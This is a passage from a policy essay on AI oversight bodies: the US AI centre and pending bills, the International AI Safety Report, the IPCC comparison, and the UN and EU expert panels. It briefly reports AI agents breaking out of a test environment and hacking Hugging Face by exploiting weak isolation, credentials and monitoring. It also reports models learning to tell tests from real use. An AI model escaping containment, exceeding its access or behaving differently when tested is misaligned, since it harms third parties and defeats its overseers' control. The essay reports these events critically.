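The events of June partly support the second view. The people who decided about Fable were in or near the White House, and the centre's director was not among them. A tester who reports to Kratsios might at least hear about such a decision beforehand. Jade Leung's two posts gave the British institute that kind of access, and the institute had more influence across government than the American centre.

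But Kratsios and Cairncross have a stake in the advice they receive. Their offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and Cairncross was among the officials who stopped the reports. If the centre's testers found that a release the White House favoured was dangerous, they would have to tell the officials who favoured it, and those officials would also decide whether anyone else found out. Leung's double role carried some of the same risk, but her institute kept publishing. Critics would worry much less about the centre's closeness to officials if it could still report in public.

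The arrangement these officials began is also informal, so their successors can easily end it. Losing three senior people is serious for a small office that already lacks a permanent director.

### What a law would protect

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (House Science Committee, 2026) would write the centre into law under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The committee took up the bill at the end of June. The bill would have prevented some of the events of 2026 but not others.

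| What happened in 2026 | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Burns lost his job after four days | Little. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, with no fixed term and no protection from dismissal |
| Executive Order 14409 left the centre out | The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy |
| Officials told the centre to pause its reports | The director could publish assessments but would not have to |
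| White House officials began managing the centre | It would stay in NIST, and the director could send advice directly to the National Security Council |
| Congress provided $10 million a year | Congress would authorise $20 million a year but would still have to vote the money each time |

The guaranteed place in interagency discussions is the most valuable part, since it would have given Fall a claim to be present in June. The freedom to publish is less valuable than it seems, because a director whom the Commerce Secretary can dismiss will hesitate to release a report that the White House wants withheld.

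The bill also treats what companies give the centre as confidential. The centre could not make it public without the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. Companies have reason to want this, because they hand over models voluntarily and would stop if the results led to fines. But if a company's own data showed the centre that a model was dangerous, a regulator could not use those data against the company. It is less clear whether the ban would cover the centre's own test results, because the centre produces them, but from models that the companies supply.

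The centre would also gain no power over companies. Participation would stay voluntary, and the bill states in three different ways that it creates no regulatory authority. The bill would expire five years after becoming law. Hiring would get somewhat easier because the centre could appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, paying each no more than the vice president earns.

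A larger bill, the draft Great American AI Act by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million for the centre, move it out of NIST and have it license the independent organisations that audit AI companies. A company would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. A clause overriding state laws put off most Democrats, so the two representatives tried to pass the draft in pieces. An attempt to raise the smaller bill's funding failed because a House rule capped that funding at $20 million. Some members of the Science Committee have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, State or War, because Commerce's main job is to promote business.

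Writing the centre into law would make it harder to abolish or redefine, which matters because it has had three names in three years. Congress could still close it by cutting off its funding, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment while leaving that office's founding law in place. Neither bill would have stopped the order against Fable, because the Commerce Department issued it under its separate export powers. To change that, Congress would have to specify what evidence the government needs before it can withdraw a model, and who must produce it. Anthropic asked for something similar on the night it received the order, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set by law and "grounded in technical facts".

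## The International AI Safety Report and the expert panels that governments set up

Anthropic wanted the government to base its decisions on technical facts, but in June 2026 the company and the Commerce Department disagreed about what the facts meant. In 2023, a group of governments had tried to avoid such disagreements among themselves by asking scientists for a single account of what researchers knew about advanced AI, so that every country could start from the same evidence.

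### A commission from Bletchley Park

On 1 and 2 November 2023, Rishi Sunak hosted ministers, researchers and the heads of AI companies at Bletchley Park. The governments attending, including those of the United States and China, issued a declaration that the most advanced AI posed particular safety risks, and promised to build a shared scientific understanding of them. Britain then commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montreal, to lead a "State of the Science" report, according to the chair's statement published by the UK government. Ministers told the UK Parliament that every country at the summit had welcomed the plan.

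The report is demand-driven because governments commissioned it, but none of them had in mind the kind of well-defined decision that Carol Weiss thought a commissioned study needed. Bengio was writing for about 30 governments with different laws and different worries about AI, and the only deadline they shared was the next summit.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules. Bengio appoints the writers, decides the scope and has the final say on the wording. Each participating government nominates one person to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. Panel members who still object to the near-final text can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix, but they can't block publication. The writers must acknowledge where experts disagree and may not recommend policies.

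Britain provides most of the administration. Its AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works, and the Crown owns the copyright. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term international host for it. This gives Britain considerable practical influence, but ministers have no power over the text under the rules. Bengio wrote that Britain's agreement to the scientists' complete independence was important to him.

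Bengio was not neutral in the debate, since he had signed both open letters on AI risk in 2023. The range of views on the writing team partly makes up for this. The team has included Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who is sceptical of predictions that superintelligence will soon remake society, and Stephen Casper, who co-wrote a paper criticising demands for too much evidence before regulation.

AI companies also review drafts. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all commented on the 2026 edition, and the writers decided which comments to accept. The companies probably have more influence through the evidence they supply. One of the main developments described in that edition is that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The writers could summarise those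 tests but could not repeat them.

The ban on recommendations made it easier for the United States and China to take part in the same project. It also limits how officials can use Bengio's report, since a legislator drafting a bill would find the available techniques and their weaknesses, but no advice on which to require.

### Two editions and the updates between them

Yoshua Bengio's team published an interim version of the International AI Safety Report in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul, and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Ninety-six experts contributed to the full edition. Thirty countries, including the United States, China, India and Brazil, nominated advisers, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD.

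Writing of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) ended on 5 December 2024, and part of it was out of date before publication because OpenAI had since announced test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had thought was out of reach. He advised readers to remember that AI had improved since the risk assessments were written.

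Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, conceded that the field was moving too quickly for a yearly publication, so his team began issuing shorter updates. The October 2025 update covered new AI abilities and what they meant for biological, cyber and oversight risks. In November, Bengio and 68 co-authors published another on safeguards and risk management. This pace is fast for commissioned science, since the Office of Technology Assessment took an average of two years to complete a study.

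The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026, before a summit in Delhi. It reported that AI agents could reliably do some coding tasks that would take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. It also warned that models had become better at telling a test from real use, so dangerous abilities might go unnoticed before release. This edition was the first to include specific scenarios and forecasts, which drew on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

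The 2026 edition also had a narrower scope. The 2025 edition had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, while the new one dealt only with risks that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities. Bengio explained that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high, and that a new UN panel would cover broader concerns. Britain's institute had dropped bias from its own work a year earlier, though nothing indicates that the British government asked Bengio to do the same. A government that follows only these two sources will now learn little about discrimination by AI systems.

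The 2026 edition names the same countries as the first, except the United States. Saif Khan, a Commerce Department official, was the American nominee in 2025. Bengio said that US officials had commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to put their name to the final version, and the department gave no reason. The administration may have objected to the contents, or just to another international project, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. The US absence did not delay publication, because no government has a veto.

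### How the climate panel gets governments to agree

The British government said that the principles behind Bengio's report were inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988 to review research on global warming. Both the report and the IPCC summarise published work without telling governments what to do, but they differ in how governments take part.

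| | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the writers | A bureau of experts, from nominations by governments and organisations | The chair |
| Who settles the wording of the summary | Governments and scientists together | The chair |
| What a government can do if it disagrees | Hold out for different wording | Have its nominee's view noted |
| How often | Six full assessments since 1988 | Five publications from May 2024 to February 2026 |
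| What governments have accepted at the end | Every line of the summary | Nothing, beyond nominating an adviser |

The scientists on the climate panel write a long report, put it through several rounds of outside review, and then draft a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates meet the authors and go through the summary line by line, proposing changes to each sentence until nobody objects to it. The authors can refuse any change that the underlying research doesn't support. This should prevent governments from inserting false statements, though they can still remove or soften true ones.

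Governments can remove much of a summary's content when they have to approve it. In 2014 Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped to lead a chapter on international cooperation for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, complained to the panel's leaders that delegates had cut almost three-quarters of the text summarizing his subject. He said they would agree only to wording that made no government uncomfortable. The full chapter was still published, but far fewer officials read the chapters than the summary.

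Seeking consensus creates a second problem, whether or not governments take part. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, cites critiques by Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) and Patt (1999), which suggest that the climate panel concentrates on expected outcomes that scientists can quantify, because those are easiest to agree on, and may play down extreme possibilities. For example, its 2007 summary projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but that range left out any rapid change in the flow of the polar ice sheets, which scientists could not yet estimate.

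In return, governments find the approved text harder to dispute. Bommasani cites Riousset and colleagues, who wrote that the summary has a "perceived binding force", since delegates who have endorsed a statement are not supposed to reopen it in climate negotiations. He also notes that the assessments were closely tied to the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. That is weaker evidence, because governments that wanted a treaty would also have wanted an assessment. Agreement about the science was not enough to stop global emissions from rising for decades after governments began approving these summaries.

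Having governments approve the report line by line would suit AI badly at the moment. The process is slow, and Bommasani points out that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, which a search for consensus tends to play down. Bengio's rules let him describe a disputed danger and say who disputes it. But no government has formally agreed to any of the report's text, so the United States could drop out in 2026 without having to retract its approval of anything.

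### Where the report turns up

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page says that members of Bengio's advisory panel also have a duty to promote the findings in their own countries. In Australia, the industry department hosts a summary, the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026*, which names the country's panel member and the Australian groups that reviewed the draft but doesn't connect the findings to any Australian decision. The summary is an example of transmission, the lowest rung on the ladder that Landry and colleagues used.

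Ministers have also cited the report to each other and to legislators. When the first edition came out, Britain's technology department, DSIT, wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, and presented the report as the fulfilment of a British promise. This is closer to symbolic use than to the other two kinds. At the Delhi summit a year later, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, and the British institute's director, Adam Beaumont, sat on a panel about what had changed between the editions, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). A public discussion like this can lead to conceptual use, but it isn't evidence of a decision.

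The report has had more effect on vocabulary. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench useless rules if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof. The United Nations' public guide, *AI explained*, uses the same term. This is conceptual use, though Bengio co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI and probably brought the idea to the UN.

The best evidence that the International AI Safety Report influenced an actual law comes from California, though the influence was indirect. The governor's working group relied on the January 2025 edition, and the group's own report then influenced SB 53. This was conceptual use, since Bengio's text shaped how the group understood the technology. But Rishi Bommasani helped write both reports, and the group would have known most of this research anyway.

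The work may also have reached European rules through people who worked on both. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the 2025 edition, was one of his vice-chairs. They were summarising safeguards research for governments while helping to decide which safeguards companies should promise. The interaction model predicts this kind of influence, but crediting it to the report is nearly impossible, because the Commission presumably chose the two men for what they already knew.

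### The UN's scientific panel

The UN panel itself resulted from commissioned advice. In 2023 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a temporary advisory body on AI. The body's final report in 2024 proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue, according to the United Nations, and the General Assembly set up both in 2025. This is a clear case of instrumental use, although people had been proposing an AI equivalent of the UN's climate panel for years, and the Assembly might have set one up without the advisers.

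Diplomats had to decide how closely the UN's AI panel should follow the climate panel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended a council of 40 member states alongside the experts, to give the science some political weight. The panel that the General Assembly created has only experts, with 40 members from every region serving in a personal capacity. It is permanent and publishes yearly reports and shorter briefs on particular subjects. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the panel's work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", the same phrase the climate panel uses.

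Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Their preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026 and covers seven areas, including the science of AI, the economy, human rights, culture and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel warned that current safeguards could not keep up with AI's growing abilities. The United Nations (2026) called the report the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI, which is true only if one discounts Bengio's earlier reports. Fewer governments backed those reports, and they concentrated on risks.

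A few days later, all 193 member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The preliminary report informed the meeting, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes, but governments went to exchange views, not to adopt rules. Mila says the next annual report will inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027. So far, delegates have at most made conceptual use of the panel's work. Anything more would be surprising, given the seven broad subjects and the lack of a pending treaty.

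The panel can also react to events. In September it warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. It blamed weaknesses in the test network's isolation, credential handling, human monitoring of the agents and the way developers train such systems (International Business Times UK, *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls*, 2026). Two days later Bengio told the Security Council that the agents had done things that would be crimes if a person did them, and that companies had "no convincing technical solutions" to the risks they admitted (Bengio, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

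He argued for urgent action, which his panel as a body may not prescribe. A scientist who believes the danger is this serious can hardly be expected to keep quiet, but governments that dislike his conclusions can now call the panel's co-chair an advocate. The climate panel has faced the same complaint about its leaders.

### The EU's panel and its alerts

Article 68 of the European Union's AI Act provides for a panel of independent experts to help the European Commission's AI Office enforce the law. The Commission appointed 60 people to the panel for two years on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). No country may have more than three nationals on the panel. Members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

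The members advise on which models to classify as risky and on how to test them. They can also send the AI Office what the Act calls a "qualified alert" on their own initiative. Under Article 90, they may do this if they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the Union, or that it meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules even though the Commission has not classified it that way. An alert has to give reasons and describe the relevant facts. The Commission can then demand documents from the company, test the model and, if necessary, order the company to restrict or withdraw it.

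Neither the Office of Technology Assessment nor SAGE had quite this power. The second reason for an alert also addresses a weakness of compute thresholds, because experts can flag a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that the panel can request information, which it will need because companies hold most of the evidence.

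The Commission may act on an alert from the panel or do nothing, so the panel's influence will depend on how the Commission responds to the first few. Panel members have signed a declaration of confidentiality, and the public might not hear about an alert that the Commission set aside.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping their developers' control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and recursive self-improvement. The attack on Hugging Face had happened more than two months earlier, when the panel was only weeks old. The European Commission's page about the panel, updated on 5 November, lists the meeting but no alert. The panel had existed for five months by then, which is too short a time to judge it on the number of alerts alone.

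Companies should find this panel hard to capture directly. Members may not work for or have a contract with a company that provides AI models, and they must publish their other interests, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The restriction does not cover the Commission's own contractors, and two panel members have ties to one. Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, which leads the consortium that the Commission pays to assess weapons risks, and Markus Anderljung works for GovAI, a partner in that consortium. Their expertise makes both obvious choices, but they may have to advise on tests that their own organisations designed.

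Bengio also sits on the EU panel, as do several others who worked on his international report, including Maksym Andriushchenko, Charlotte Stix and Fredrik Heintz. Not many people know the field well enough for this work, and it helps that they know each other. But when the international report, the UN panel and the EU panel give the same warning, a minister is hearing it partly from the same people.

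### Whether scientists should build consensus themselves

Bommasani divides the work of informing policy into producing evidence, summarising it and forming a scientific consensus about it. Universities and companies produce evidence, and he considers Bengio's report the best summary available. In 2025, before the UN panel existed, he argued that nobody was forming a consensus and that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, should do it.

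More than 16,000 people from many countries and branches of the field attended NeurIPS in person in 2024. Bommasani argues that the process is legitimate because any scientist can take part, and that the conference's reputation would make the result credible to officials. He thinks the summits are too political for the purpose. In 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of addressing every kind of AI risk, and in Paris in 2025 her successor, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

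He proposes three cheap pilots. A standing working group could meet through the year and report at the conference. A special track could invite papers that weigh conflicting evidence or survey what scientists believe. The conference could also hold debates on disputed questions and poll its members before and after. He suggests starting with two subjects on which regulators need technical help. One is which model tests to trust, since the AI Act tells companies to follow the "state of the art" in evaluation and scientists haven't agreed what that is. The other is how to set thresholds, since researchers still disagree about compute.

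Bommasani expects many of his colleagues to object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. He replies that NeurIPS already uses peer review to help decide which findings count as credible, accepts papers on AI policy, and has broadened its scope throughout its history. He also wants the conference to avoid ideological questions, such as whether governments should regulate AI at all.

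Others will object that AI researchers disagree too much. Some expect AI to replace all human labour within a few years, while others see it as an important but ordinary technology. Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely before they reached a consensus, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure progress towards it. He gives the example of open models, where Bengio's report found that experts broadly agree the right question is how much danger a model adds, even though they dispute the answer.

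Bommasani's reply to a third objection, about industry influence, is less convincing. Companies employ many of the people who attend NeurIPS, provide much of its money and have staff among its leaders. He thinks the conference could manage this the way it handles conflicts of interest in paper review. Those rules work because another reviewer can replace one who has a conflict. But a large share of the field has the same conflict over which tests the law should require of AI companies, and there may be too few experts without one to replace them.

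Singapore's government brought researchers together in April 2025 and again in May 2026 to agree on the most important problems in AI safety research. The second meeting produced Singapore AISI's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which gives more attention to autonomous agents and misuse than the first meeting's results did, because both had grown over the year. It leaves open the question of what to require, which researchers find harder to agree on than what to study.

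A statement from NeurIPS would also lack the force of the climate panel's summaries, because no government would have approved or even requested it. Like other work that researchers push, it would depend on officials' willingness to read it. That matters less for the choice of tests than for most subjects, because the AI Office has to judge whether companies' evaluations meet the legal standard. A clear answer from thousands of researchers about which tests to use would help it do that, even if it had not asked for one.
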